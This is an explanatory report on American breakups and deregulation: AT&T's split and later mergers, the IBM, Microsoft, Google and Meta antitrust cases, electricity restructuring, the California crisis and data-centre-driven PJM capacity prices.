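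Watzinger and Schnitzer compared Bell's successors with an artificial Bell built from the patent counts of other companies (49 per cent IBM, 40 per cent Kodak and 11 per cent General Electric). The successors filed 107 fewer patents a year than the comparison predicts, a shortfall equal to 24 per cent of Bell's earlier average, but about 16 more a year of the patents that later inventors cited most. AT&T seems to have concentrated on its more important projects. The comparison isn't ideal, though, because the government's case against IBM had just ended, which may have changed how IBM behaved too.

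Watzinger and Schnitzer also point to four Nobel prizes for work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990. This is weaker evidence, because one was for a discovery made in 1982, before the breakup took effect, and such work often takes years. The laboratory's later history supports the pessimists better. In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business and most of Bell Labs as Lucent, which cut research heavily after the telecommunications crash of 2001. Lucent merged with the French firm Alcatel in 2006, the merged company withdrew from basic physics in 2008, and Nokia bought it in 2016.

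Other large companies also cut back their central laboratories in these decades, so Bell Labs might have shrunk even if AT&T had not been broken up. The monopoly had also hindered some research. A Bell engineer built an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T kept it secret because it feared that people would make fewer calls if their calls could be recorded. Patent counts can't settle whether the benefits of a more competitive industry outweighed a smaller chance of another invention as important as the transistor.

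### The mergers

The limits on the regional companies were meant to last only as long as their local monopolies, which Greene expected new technology to weaken. Congress acted before that happened. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 replaced the decree and let the regional companies sell long-distance service once the FCC judged that they had opened their local networks to competitors, as U.S. Congress' *Transition in the Long Distance Telephone Industry* explains. In return, AT&T and MCI could enter local service, largely by leasing the regional companies' lines at regulated prices.

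The regional companies gained more from this exchange. In 1999 they began to win permission to sell long-distance service. In 2004 an appeals court struck down important parts of the leasing rules, and AT&T stopped seeking new residential customers that summer. The local companies then bought the long-distance ones.

| Regional company in 1984 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Southwestern Bell | Became SBC, which bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name |
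| Pacific Telesis | Bought by SBC in 1997 |
| Ameritech | Bought by SBC in 1999 |
| BellSouth | Bought by the new AT&T in 2006 |
| Bell Atlantic | Merged with GTE in 2000 to form Verizon, which bought MCI in 2006 |
| NYNEX | Bought by Bell Atlantic in 1997 |
| US West | Bought by Qwest in 2000, and now part of Lumen |

The most recent deals are mainly about fibre and mobile networks. In January 2026 Verizon completed its purchase of Frontier for about $20 billion including debt, regaining many local networks it had sold to Frontier in 2010 and 2016. The following month AT&T completed its $5.75 billion purchase of most of Lumen's home fibre business, which has many customers in cities that US West once served, such as Denver, Phoenix and Seattle. In August 2025 AT&T had agreed to pay about $23 billion for radio spectrum from EchoStar, which gave up its plan to run its own complete national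 mobile network.

These mergers undid the central separation of 1984, since AT&T and Verizon each sell both local and long-distance service. But both companies buy their network equipment from suppliers such as Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung instead of making it, and their customers can connect any approved device. The old subsidy is also no longer hidden. Carriers now pay into a federal fund that supports service for poor households and in areas that are expensive to serve, and most show the charge on the bill.

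The local monopoly central to Baxter's theory has also weakened. AT&T and Verizon mostly run home networks in different regions, but their mobile networks compete nationwide with each other and with T-Mobile. Cable companies also sell telephone and internet service over their own wires. By 2023, about three-quarters of American adults lived in homes with a mobile phone and no landline.

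## Why were IBM and Microsoft never broken up?

On 8 January 1982, the day AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, the Justice Department dropped its case against IBM, the largest computer maker, without winning any concessions. A judge ordered the breakup of Microsoft in June 2000, but an appeals court threw out the order a year later. Both companies later lost ground to newer rivals, and economists and lawyers still disagree about whether the lawsuits contributed.

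### IBM: thirteen years without a verdict

In the early 1970s IBM employed more than a quarter of a million people and took in $10 billion a year, according to Reason's *IBM* (1974). Competitors and the government had filed a dozen antitrust suits against it since 1968. The Justice Department's suit, filed on 17 January 1969, the last working day of the Johnson administration, accused IBM of monopolising the market for general-purpose computers.

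The Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum on the 1969 Case* (1995) lists the charges against IBM. IBM sold hardware and software for a single price, so independent software companies had to compete with programs that seemed to be free. The government also accused IBM of building "fighting machines", models with unusually low expected profits that it aimed at markets where rivals were gaining. IBM allegedly announced some products when it had reason to believe it couldn't deliver them on time, which encouraged customers to wait instead of buying from a competitor. The government asked the court to break up the company.

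The IBM trial began in May 1975. History of Information's *The Antitrust Case, U.S. v. IBM, is Tried and Eventually Withdrawn* counts more than 950 witnesses, 87 of them in court, and 30 million pages of documents. Levy and Weizer, in *System Error*, put the Justice Department's costs at $1 million to $2 million a year, or $13 million to $26 million over the whole case.

The government's position weakened as the case went on. Control Data, a rival computer maker, settled its own suit in January 1973 and destroyed an index of IBM documents that government lawyers had been using. Telex, which made equipment that plugged into IBM computers, won at trial that year but lost on appeal in 1975. IBM later won most of the other private suits.

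The market was changing too. By 1982 IBM was competing with Japanese manufacturers, American companies whose machines ran IBM's programs, and makers of smaller computers. This made its market share harder to define. Suppose IBM accounted for $70 of every $100 in sales of large computer systems. If the court also counted $100 in sales of smaller machines, $20 of it IBM's, the company's share would fall from 70 to 45 per cent even though its sales hadn't changed.

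William Baxter, the head of the Department of Justice's antitrust division, reviewed the case against IBM for six months and declared it "without merit". He said that IBM still had a very large market share and might even have a monopoly, but that it had obtained this position legally and the evidence of unlawful practices since then was "very, very weak". He also refused IBM's request to end a 1956 consent decree that regulated how it sold its machines. The department didn't agree to phase out the decree until 1996, in its *United States' Memorandum in Support of Judgment Modification*.

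Baxter may have had other reasons. The lawyer James Goodale warned at the time, in *AT&T and IBM*, that outsiders can never know exactly why a plaintiff drops a case. But the financial analysts and lawyers quoted in *End of Action on I.B.M. Follows Erosion of its Dominant Position*, a news report from January 1982, weren't surprised by the dismissal, and one said the case "didn't have a ghost of a chance".

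### Microsoft: a breakup ordered and annulled

Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90 per cent of personal computers in the late 1990s. Users wanted the operating system with the most programs, and developers wrote programs for the system with the most users, so a new operating system had little chance. Netscape's Navigator, a web browser, and Java, a programming language, threatened to change this because both let developers write programs that could run on any operating system.

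The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson's findings of fact, issued in November 1999, described how Microsoft had fought Netscape's Navigator browser and Sun's Java. It stopped computer makers from removing its own browser, Internet Explorer, made deals with internet providers to keep Navigator off their customers' computers, and misled Java developers. But Jackson found too little evidence that Navigator and Java would already have produced real competition for Windows if Microsoft had left them alone.

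On 7 June 2000 Judge Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one with Windows and the other with its applications, including Office. An independent applications company would have had a reason to write Office for other operating systems, which would have made those systems more attractive. He issued the order without holding a hearing to take evidence on whether it would work.

In the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), seven appeals judges all agreed that Microsoft had broken the law to protect its monopoly. They rejected a second charge, that it had tried to monopolise browsers, and sent back a third for reconsideration. They overturned the breakup order because Jackson had held no hearing on it, had not adequately explained his choice, and had relied on charges that did not all survive the appeal. They also removed him from the case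 for giving secret interviews to reporters.

The judges then made a breakup harder to obtain. They wrote that the government needed "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between Microsoft's conduct and its monopoly to justify a breakup than it had needed to win the case. They also pointed out that courts had rarely dissolved a company that had grown as a single unit, partly because doing so is difficult. The Cato Institute's *Microsoft Decision*, which welcomed the ruling, concluded from this that a breakup was effectively ruled out. Most of the legal experts eWeek contacted disagreed, because the next judge could still order one.

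On 6 September 2001, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek to break up Microsoft because it wanted a quicker remedy. It settled with the company that November. The settlement barred Microsoft from retaliating against computer makers that promoted rival software, and required it to disclose technical information that other companies needed to make their programs work with Windows. Nine states sought stricter terms. The new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, refused to make Microsoft publish Internet Explorer's source code or distribute Java. She called the Java proposal "market engineering" because it would have helped one competitor. In 2004 the appeals court upheld her decision in an opinion by Chief Judge Douglas Ginsburg. The settlement's restrictions lasted until 2011.

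### Why AT&T was different

AT&T's local companies already had separate names, accounts and regulators, and under Baxter's theory the split belonged between the regulated monopoly and the competitive businesses that depended on it. IBM and Microsoft had no regulated part to separate, so a court would have had to decide which engineers, patents and programs went to each new company. Judges are poorly placed to make those decisions.

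AT&T also agreed to its breakup, so Judge Greene never ruled on whether it had broken the law, and the government never had to prove that illegal conduct had caused its dominance. AT&T had a reason to settle because it wanted to be free of its 1956 decree. Neither IBM nor Microsoft stood to gain anything comparable from a breakup.

Slow proceedings hurt antitrust cases more in computing than in telephony. AT&T's local monopoly was still intact after seven years of litigation, whereas IBM's market had changed almost beyond recognition after thirteen. The judges in the Microsoft case said that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". Jackson tried to avoid this problem and ordered a breakup in only two years, but the order failed partly because he had skipped a hearing to save time.

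Changes of government explain less about either outcome than is often claimed. Under the Reagan administration, Baxter dropped the IBM case and broke up AT&T on the same day. In April 1981 he had promised to "litigate it to the eyeballs" against AT&T, a promise that Time's *The Justice Department ends its antitrust cases* recalled when both cases ended. In the Microsoft case, the department was still defending the breakup before the appeals court in February 2001, a month after George W. Bush took office. It gave up only after the court had made a breakup harder to win. A different administration might have kept trying, but it would have faced the same legal test.

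### Did the suits work without a breakup?

Defenders of the IBM case argue that it restrained the company even though the government never won. Their best evidence is that IBM began to sell software separately. In December 1968, while the Justice Department was investigating it, IBM said it would start charging separately for some of its software and services, which had been included in the price of its computers. It published the details in June 1969. From 1970 customers paid separately for many application programs and for training and engineering help, though the basic operating system was still included. Independent software companies no longer had to compete with IBM versions of those programs that came at no extra charge.

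The investigation probably influenced this decision, since IBM's lawyers knew that the single price was hard to defend. But IBM also had commercial reasons. Software was becoming expensive to produce, and customers who needed little help were paying for those who needed a lot. IBM made the announcement a month before the government sued, so any legal pressure came from private suits and the threat of a government one.

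IBM's conduct guidelines are further evidence that it took the law seriously. The booklet, issued for all employees at some point after 1973, had a chapter on antitrust theory and the text of the 1956 decree. The legal scholar Tim Wu has argued that this caution helped create the personal computer industry. IBM bought the operating system for its first personal computer, released in 1981, from Microsoft and let Microsoft sell it to other manufacturers, so competitors could build compatible machines. But the IBM team was also trying to finish the computer in about a year, and buying existing parts was the fastest way to do it.

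A similar argument credits the Microsoft case with protecting Google. Microsoft controlled the browser that most people used in the early 2000s and could have made Google harder to reach. There is some direct evidence that the settlement restrained Microsoft. In 2007 Google complained that Windows Vista favoured Microsoft's own tool for searching a computer's files, and Microsoft agreed to change Vista. Bill Gates said in 2019 that the case had distracted him and that Microsoft had lost the market for phone software as a result. But he had an obvious interest in blaming the government, and being distracted by the case is different from being restrained by it. The settlement did little for Navigator, the product at the centre of the case, which never recovered. Internet Explorer's share continued to rise for a few years.

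The economists Robert Crandall and Clifford Winston reviewed the evidence on American antitrust policy in 2003 and found little sign that monopolisation cases, including those the government had won, had benefited consumers. Their argument therefore goes beyond IBM and Microsoft. Levy and Weizer argue that the IBM suit raised computer prices. This is plausible, since a company accused of selling "fighting machines" too cheaply has a reason to keep its prices up. The economist Jonathan Baker replied to Crandall and Winston that studies of individual cases miss the main benefit of antitrust law, its deterrent effect on companies that are never sued. He pointed to periods of weak or suspended enforcement, when companies formed cartels and merged into monopolies.

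To settle the dispute, we would need to know what IBM and Microsoft would have done if nobody had sued them. We have no second IBM for comparison, and the microprocessor arrived between the government's complaint and the start of the trial, so we can't separate the effect of the lawsuit from that of the new technology. The unbundling of software and the change to Vista are the strongest evidence that legal pressure restrained the companies, because in both cases the company changed a specific practice that had been challenged. Claims that the suits produced the personal computer industry or Google are much harder to support.

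### Google and the threat from AI

Since 2020 the US government has asked courts to break up Google twice and Meta once, and it has lost all three times. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

| Case | Filed | What the government wanted separated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | January 1969 | Parts of IBM's computer business | Government dropped the case, January 1982 |
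| AT&T | November 1974 | Equipment manufacturing, and some or all local companies | AT&T agreed to give up its local companies, January 1982 |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | Windows from applications | Judge ordered a breakup, June 2000; appeals court annulled it, June 2001 |
| Google search | October 2020 | Chrome, and possibly Android later | Judge refused, September 2025 |
| Meta | December 2020 | Instagram and WhatsApp | Judge found no monopoly, November 2025 |
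| Google advertising | January 2023 | The AdX exchange, and possibly the ad server later | Judge refused, September 2026 |

In the search case, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google illegally protected its monopoly by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine. Google's share of searches had grown from 80 per cent in 2009 to 89 per cent in 2020, and the contracts covered about half of all American searches. The government wanted Google to sell Chrome, its browser, which carried another 20 per cent of those searches.

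In *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) wrote that the emergence of generative AI "changed the course of this case". No witness at the original trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day and its own Gemini app about 140 million.

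Competition from AI only partly explains why Google avoided a breakup, though Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) concluded that it was the reason. Mehta thought the new competitors gave him reason to be cautious, and he relied on this most directly when he refused to ban Google's payments for default placement, since AI companies now had the money to compete for it. But he also found that AI had not yet "fundamentally altered market dynamics" in search. Microsoft had added AI to Bing without gaining share, and Google's AI summaries had increased searches on Google by 1.5 to 2 per cent. He therefore rejected Google's claim that banning exclusive contracts was enough.

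The judge's specific reasons for leaving Chrome with Google came mostly from the Microsoft case and would have applied even without chatbots. The illegal contracts had helped Google keep its monopoly, but so had the quality of its search engine, and he could not attribute enough of its dominance to the contracts to justify a sale. Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restrictions. More than 80 per cent of Chrome's users were outside the United States, and the browser depended on Google's computers, security systems and engineers. The government's own expert expected a sale to move only about 7 per cent of the market to rivals.

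AI had a clearer effect on the remedies Mehta did order. He banned exclusive contracts for the Gemini app as well as for search, so that Google couldn't use the same method to dominate chatbots. Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results while they build their own systems. The order took effect on 3 February 2026 and lasts six years.

Google has appealed, asking the court to overturn the whole ruling or, failing that, to deny AI companies access to the data because they are succeeding without it (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, 2026). The government wants the appeals court to reconsider a ban on payments. The states argue in their filing that without one, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Dreid, *States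 Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026).

The remedies in the Google search case have been slow to start. At a hearing on 30 October 2026, Judge Mehta said he was worried about the delays (Koenig 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). In November, the committee of experts overseeing the order told him that Google could supply search results to AI companies while preventing those companies from "grounding", which means feeding the results to a model to support its answers (Koenig, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*).

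### Google's advertising business and Meta

In the advertising case against Google, the government seemed to have an advantage it had lacked against Microsoft, because Google had acquired much of the business. When someone opens a web page, the publisher's ad server offers the advertising space and an exchange runs an auction for it. Google got the leading ad server when it bought DoubleClick in 2008, and it launched its exchange, AdX, a year later. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally tied the two together.

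She still refused to order Google to sell AdX. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* explains that she applied the test from the Microsoft case and found that lawful advantages, such as the many advertisers who already bought through Google, had also sustained its position. She had not found the DoubleClick purchase itself anticompetitive, and Google had since combined the two products. Digiday's *Why Google's ad business escaped a breakup* reports that during the trial she also worried that there was no credible buyer and that appeals could delay a sale for years, whereas new rules could take effect within a year.

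Google must instead let rival ad servers receive bids from AdX and stop using several auction rules that favoured it. The government's expert estimated that ending just one of these rules would reduce AdX's fee from 20 per cent to about 16.6 per cent. A publisher that sold $100 of advertising would then keep about $83.40 instead of $80.

The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief". Montoya (2026) argues in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that the ruling changes very little for Google's monopolies. The European Commission had already taken the view that only a sale would solve the problem (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). The rules will last six years, not the 15 the government requested. The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds* reports that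 Google plans to appeal. In mid-November 2026 the two sides were still working out the final terms, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*.

The case against Meta failed at an earlier stage. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, wanted Meta to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had bought in 2012 and 2014. Both had been independent companies with their own apps, so it was unusually clear how Meta could be divided. But in November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta no longer had a monopoly, if it had ever had one, because it competed with TikTok and YouTube. According to Gulf News' *Monopoly case*, he cited figures showing that Americans spent only 17 per cent of their Facebook time and 7 per cent of their Instagram time looking at content from friends.

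The FTC appealed in January 2026. One of its officials said that Boasberg had made "a fundamental error" by considering only Meta's position at the time of the trial, which let him ignore its earlier conduct. Meta replied that friends' posts had fallen below 15 per cent of what users see in Facebook's feed and were only 5 per cent on Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). Under Boasberg's approach, a company that buys its rivals can escape a breakup if new ones appear before the trial ends. But breaking up a company that has already lost its monopoly would do little for competition. The appeals court that decided the Microsoft case will hear this appeal and the one about Google search in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

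## What did electricity deregulation take apart?

Between 1978 and 2000, Congress, federal regulators and state legislatures, rather than a court, weakened the American electric utilities' monopoly. In about a third of the states, many power stations passed to companies that sell electricity at market prices, while the old utilities kept the local wires. Most people call this deregulation, but economists usually say "restructuring" because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) still oversees wholesale electricity and can withdraw a seller's permission to charge market prices.

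### How the monopoly loosened

For most of the twentieth century, one company in each territory generated electricity, carried it over high-voltage transmission lines, distributed it to homes and sent bills. A state commission regulated its prices. Legislatures treated the whole business, not only the wires, as a natural monopoly because large power stations made cheaper electricity than small ones.

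The historian Richard Hirsh described in *Power Loss* (1999), and again in a postscript, *Fifteen Years Later* (2013), how the case for monopoly weakened. In the late 1960s the technology of power stations stopped improving, which Hirsh calls "technological stasis". He attributes this both to the hardware and to the behaviour of managers, engineers and manufacturers. The 1973 oil shock then raised the cost of every fuel, and utilities had to raise their prices because they had no better stations to offset the increase. Customers cut back, and state commissions that had readily approved new stations began to press for energy efficiency instead.

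Using Hughes's term, Hirsh dates the system's loss of "momentum" to these years. Electricity use kept growing by about 2 per cent a year from 1973 to 2012, enough to double over the period. But the utilities' managers were losing control over who could build power stations.

Congress passed the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act (PURPA) in 1978 to save energy, not to end the utilities' monopoly. The act made utilities buy electricity from outside producers that used renewable energy or cogeneration, which gets both electricity and useful heat from the same fuel. These producers could often match the utilities' costs, which suggested that generation was not a natural monopoly, even if the wires were.

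The Energy Policy Act of 1992 opened the wholesale market to more independent producers. But these producers needed lines owned by utilities that had their own power stations, much as MCI had needed AT&T's local exchanges. FERC's Order 888 of 1996 therefore required utilities to carry competitors' electricity on the same terms as their own. Several regions also handed control of their lines to an independent system operator, a non-profit organisation that schedules the power stations but owns neither stations nor lines.

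### Why some states wanted a market

Borenstein and Bushnell (2015), in *The U.S. Electricity Industry After 20 Years of Restructuring*, argue that the main political motive for restructuring was to make somebody else pay for old investments. Regulated prices follow the average cost of all the power stations, including what the utility still owes on them, while market prices follow the running cost of the most expensive station needed at the time.

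Suppose 70 per cent of a region's electricity comes from nuclear and coal stations that cost $20 a megawatt-hour (MWh) to run, and 30 per cent from gas-fired stations that cost $40. Running costs average $26, and repaying the cost of construction adds $20, so a regulated utility charges $46. In a market with plenty of spare capacity, the price is the running cost of a gas-fired station, $40. A factory that buys there saves $6 per MWh, but the utility still owes the same construction debt. If everyone paid $40, the utility would be $6 short on every MWh, and its shareholders would bear the loss.

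The gap was widest where utilities had built expensive nuclear plants or signed costly PURPA contracts. Cato Institute's *Electricity Restructuring* reports that households in California and the Northeast paid as much as 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, about twice the price in some neighbouring regions. Large industrial customers wanted to buy at the lower wholesale price. The utilities answered that state commissions had approved these investments. Nearly every restructuring plan let them recover all or almost all of the unpaid cost through extra charges to customers, including those who had hoped to avoid it.

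### The California crisis

California passed its restructuring law in 1996 and opened its market on 31 March 1998. The utilities sold many of their power stations to independent companies and bought electricity back at prices that changed daily or hourly. The law barred them from signing long-term contracts at fixed prices, because lawmakers expected new competitors to push prices down. It also froze retail prices until the utilities had paid off their old debts, or until the end of March 2002 at the latest.

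This worked for two years. Wholesale electricity cost about $20 a MWh at first, and the difference between that and the frozen retail price went towards the debts. But with retail prices frozen, the utilities would lose money on every sale if wholesale prices rose far enough.

Supplies tightened in the spring of 2000. Dry weather had lowered the reservoirs behind the dams of Oregon and Washington, which exported electricity to California. Natural gas prices were climbing, and a strong economy was raising demand. Many power stations shut down just as electricity prices rose. Their owners cited maintenance and pollution limits, but state officials accused them of withholding supply. Recordings of traders at Enron and other companies later supported the accusation.

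A company doesn't need a large share of the market to profit from withholding power. Suppose it can generate 1,000 megawatts at a cost of $30 a MWh and the market price is $50. At full output, it earns $20,000 an hour. If supply is so tight that shutting down 100 megawatts raises the price to $150, the remaining 900 megawatts earn $108,000 an hour. *Deregulation, Market Power, and Prices* (MacKay and Mercadal, 2022) cites research showing that generating companies in California charged about twice their costs, even though each had less than 10 per cent of the market.

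Most customers had no reason to resist by using less electricity, because the freeze hid the wholesale price. The exception was San Diego, where the utility had sold its power stations for more than expected, so it paid off its debts and its freeze ended in July 1999. Its customers felt the increase in wholesale prices at once and protested. The system operator then capped wholesale prices at levels between $250 and $750, but generators often sold electricity to other states instead, and FERC removed the caps in December 2000. The average wholesale price peaked at more than $300 in February 2001.

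The two larger utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric and Southern California Edison, could charge customers only about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour for generation while paying 30 cents or more. They therefore lost at least $120 a month on a household that used 500 kilowatt-hours. Pacific Gas and Electric declared bankruptcy in April 2001, and Edison came close. In the first half of that year, the system operator declared its most serious level of emergency 38 times, which triggered rolling blackouts.

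The state ended the crisis by taking over much of the market. From January 2001 it bought electricity on the utilities' behalf and signed $43 billion of long-term contracts at about $70 a MWh. Regulators raised retail prices, and conservation programmes helped cut peak demand by almost 9 per cent that year. In September 2001 California ended most customers' right to choose a supplier. By early 2002 the wholesale price had fallen to between $30 and $35 a MWh, so the contracts committed the state to paying about twice the market price.

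Pennsylvania passed its deregulation law in the same year as California but let its utilities keep their power stations and sign long-term contracts. It had no comparable crisis, which suggests that California's rules caused much of the damage. However, Pennsylvania also started with surplus generating capacity, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the rules.

### Which states turned back

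By October 2000, 23 states and the District of Columbia had passed laws letting customers choose their electricity supplier. According to *Economic Theories of Regulation* (2004), no state adopted such a law in the years after 2000, and eight states delayed, suspended or abandoned their plans. Arizona, Arkansas, Montana and Nevada rescinded their restructuring measures.

Regret grew again when temporary price freezes expired in other states. In January 2007 prices rose by 26 per cent for customers of one Illinois utility and 55 per cent for those of another. Virginia restored a form of regulation that year, though Hirsh notes that its prices still rose sharply afterwards. Maryland's governor proposed something similar in 2009, but the proposal failed.

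Borenstein and Bushnell describe the period after 2002 as a halt more than a retreat. States that had not yet acted mostly kept the old system, while most that had sold their power stations kept the new one. This is how ownership and control changed in the states that restructured:

| Activity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Local utility, at regulated prices | Independent companies or affiliates of the utility, at market prices |
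| Transmission | Local utility | Utilities mostly still own the lines, but an independent operator controls their use |
| Local distribution | Local utility | Still the local utility, at regulated prices |
| Retail sale | Local utility | Competing suppliers in some states, though most households stay with the utility |

Independent producers generated 1.6 per cent of US electricity in 1997, 25 per cent in 2002 and just under 35 per cent in 2012. The Southeast and much of the Pacific Northwest, where prices were already low, hardly took part in deregulation. Retail monopoly is still the norm. According to *Retail Electric Competition and Natural Monopoly*, most customers can choose their supplier in only 13 states and the District of Columbia.

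Even generation was separated from the utilities less completely than it appeared. MacKay and Mercadal found that many utilities transferred their power stations to a sister company under the same parent and kept buying electricity from it. Others sold all their stations to a single buyer, which replaced one dominant local producer with another.

Independent system operators spread further than any other part of deregulation, and now cover several states that never seriously considered competition in generation or retail. Borenstein and Bushnell call them perhaps the clearest success of deregulation, because neighbouring utilities had been missing trades worth billions of dollars.

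### Why lower costs did not bring lower bills

Power stations did become more efficient. Independent companies don't publish the detailed costs that regulated utilities must report, so Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram (2007), whose study Borenstein and Bushnell review, looked at stations that were still regulated but belonged to utilities in states pursuing restructuring. They found modest savings, largely in labour, compared with regulated stations in other states and with publicly owned ones.

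Nuclear plants improved more. Davis and Wolfram (2012) found that between 1998 and 2010, output at plants sold to independent companies rose by 10 per cent relative to plants that stayed under regulation. They valued the extra electricity at $2.5 billion a year. Output per plant was rising across the industry, so the change of owner explains only part of the total increase at the plants that were sold.

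Having one operator schedule power stations across a whole region also saved money, because a cheap station in one utility's territory could replace an expensive one in another's. The economist Steve Cicala (2022) compared hourly records from regions that adopted market scheduling at different dates between 1999 and 2012, and estimated that the change cut production costs by about 5 per cent.

MacKay and Mercadal asked whether customers received any of these savings. From 1994 to 2016, they compared 78 utilities in 17 restructured states with utilities of similar size, fuel mix and fuel costs in states that kept regulation. They attributed differences in how prices changed between the two groups to restructuring. Costs fell in the restructured states, but prices rose. The gap between retail prices and the fuel cost of the most expensive stations grew by $15 a MWh more than in the regulated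 states, equal to 19 per cent of 1999 prices. About $9 of this increase arose in the wholesale market, where few new competitors had appeared.

They attribute the wider gap to market power, the ability of a seller to hold prices above the competitive level. But they count only fuel as a cost, so the gap also includes revenue that repays the construction of power stations. Knowledge Problem's *Have Electricity Prices Risen Due to Market Power?* cites Bushnell's point that, in simpler comparisons of average prices, prices in restructured states other than California have not risen much faster than in regulated ones. This objection is weaker against a study that matches individual utilities.

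Borenstein and Bushnell think natural gas matters more. In the example above, if gas-fired stations' costs double from $40 to $80, the regulated price rises from $46 to $58 because gas supplies 30 per cent of the electricity. The market price rises from $40 to $80 because a gas-fired station sets the price paid to every station. If nuclear and coal stations then cut their running costs by 10 per cent, the regulated price falls by $1.40, but the market price stays at $80 and the owners keep the saving.

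Gas prices nearly tripled in the first half of the 2000s. Nuclear and coal plants that their owners had recently considered a burden became very profitable, and customers turned against restructuring. After 2009, gas became cheap again and the pressure to re-regulate faded.

MacKay and Mercadal reply that the gap between prices and costs kept widening even as gas prices fell in the later part of the period they studied. This is good evidence that gas can't explain everything, but gas may still have been important in the years when customers were angriest. The two accounts agree on the main point, that competition improved the power stations without lowering bills.

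### Data centres and the PJM auctions

The latest test is in the area run by PJM, the system operator for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. Besides its hourly electricity market, PJM holds capacity auctions, through which it pays power stations to be available in a future year and some customers to promise to cut their use when supplies are short. Every accepted megawatt normally receives the same price, whether it comes from a new station or one that has run for forty years.

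The price for 2024/25 was $28.92 per megawatt per day. It then rose more than ninefold in a single auction.

| Delivery year | Auction held | Price per megawatt-day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | July 2024 | $269.92 | Higher still around Baltimore ($466.35) and in Dominion's zone ($444.26) |
| 2026/27 | July 2025 | $329.17 | At the price cap |
| 2027/28 | December 2025 | $333.44 | At the cap, about 6,500 megawatts short of the reliability target |
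| 2028/29 | July 2026 | $325.00 | At the cap, 6,831 megawatts short |

A complaint by Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, led to an agreement to limit capacity prices. S&P Global (2025) reports that FERC approved it in April 2025, with a cap of about $325 per megawatt-day and a floor of about $175. At the cap, a household that draws 3 kilowatts at peak times would pay about $356 a year for capacity, compared with $32 at the 2024/25 price, if its supplier passes on the full amount.

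Data centres are the main reason demand is growing. National Law Review's *PJM’s Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers* (2026) reports that PJM expects large new customers to add about 70 gigawatts of demand by 2038, while roughly 15 gigawatts of generating capacity has closed since 2022. Mondaq's *PJM Takes A Step Forward In Dealing With Capacity Shortfall* (2026) quotes a report in which PJM blamed its shortage partly on an "unprecedented surge in data center load" that new power stations could not match in time.

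High prices have so far attracted little of the new supply they are meant to encourage. According to PJM (2026), the July auction secured 138,318 megawatts, of which only 525 came from new stations or upgrades. Permits, construction and connection to the grid take years, and the cap limits what investors can expect to earn. In the meantime, most of the money goes to existing stations. The head of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association complained in a statement quoted by Utility Dive that customers were "overpaying the same legacy plants".

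PJM has therefore proposed an auction, the Reliability Backstop, that would offer new power stations commitments of up to 15 years. These would move much of the risk from the stations' owners to their customers, as regulation used to do. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* explains that FERC accepted the plan on 29 September 2026 but suspended it until 28 February 2027, mainly because it was dissatisfied with how PJM would divide the cost. On 9 October FERC approved a register of large users but rejected PJM's plan to let data centres connect without matching new capacity if they agreed to reduce their use before emergencies. T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’* reports that FERC thought this would intrude on the states' authority over retail prices.

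Some politicians want to go further and let utilities generate power again. Maryland has kept its utilities out of generation for decades, but a February 2026 bill would have let them build and own power stations. Exelon, which owns the Baltimore utility BGE, backed the idea. The Baltimore Banner's *Maryland bill would let BGE build natural gas plants* reports that the state's advocate for utility customers objected to a clause that let utilities recover costs "stranded for any reason". If BGE built a station for data centres that never opened, its customers would still have to pay for it, as customers did for unwanted nuclear plants in the 1990s. Lawmakers also considered a study of leaving PJM, according to WYPR's *Gov. Moore’s landmark energy proposal immediately met with Maryland lawmakers’ red pens* (2026).

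In April Maryland's legislature passed a broader package, the Utility RELIEF Act. CBS News' *Measure to reduce energy costs passes in Maryland legislature* (2026) reports that it requires data centres to pay for the infrastructure they need and utilities to base their prices on past costs instead of forecasts. The utilities still have a monopoly over the local wires, so no competitor can force them to charge less.

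The District of Columbia's council addressed the same problem in a law it passed in December 2026. One disputed provision concerned the return on equity, the profit that regulators allow a utility to earn on its shareholders' money. Martucci (2026) reports in *DC council passes sweeping energy, utility reform legislation* that the council softened a proposal to tie this profit to a changing benchmark based on US Treasury debt.

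## How was leaded gasoline removed from every country?

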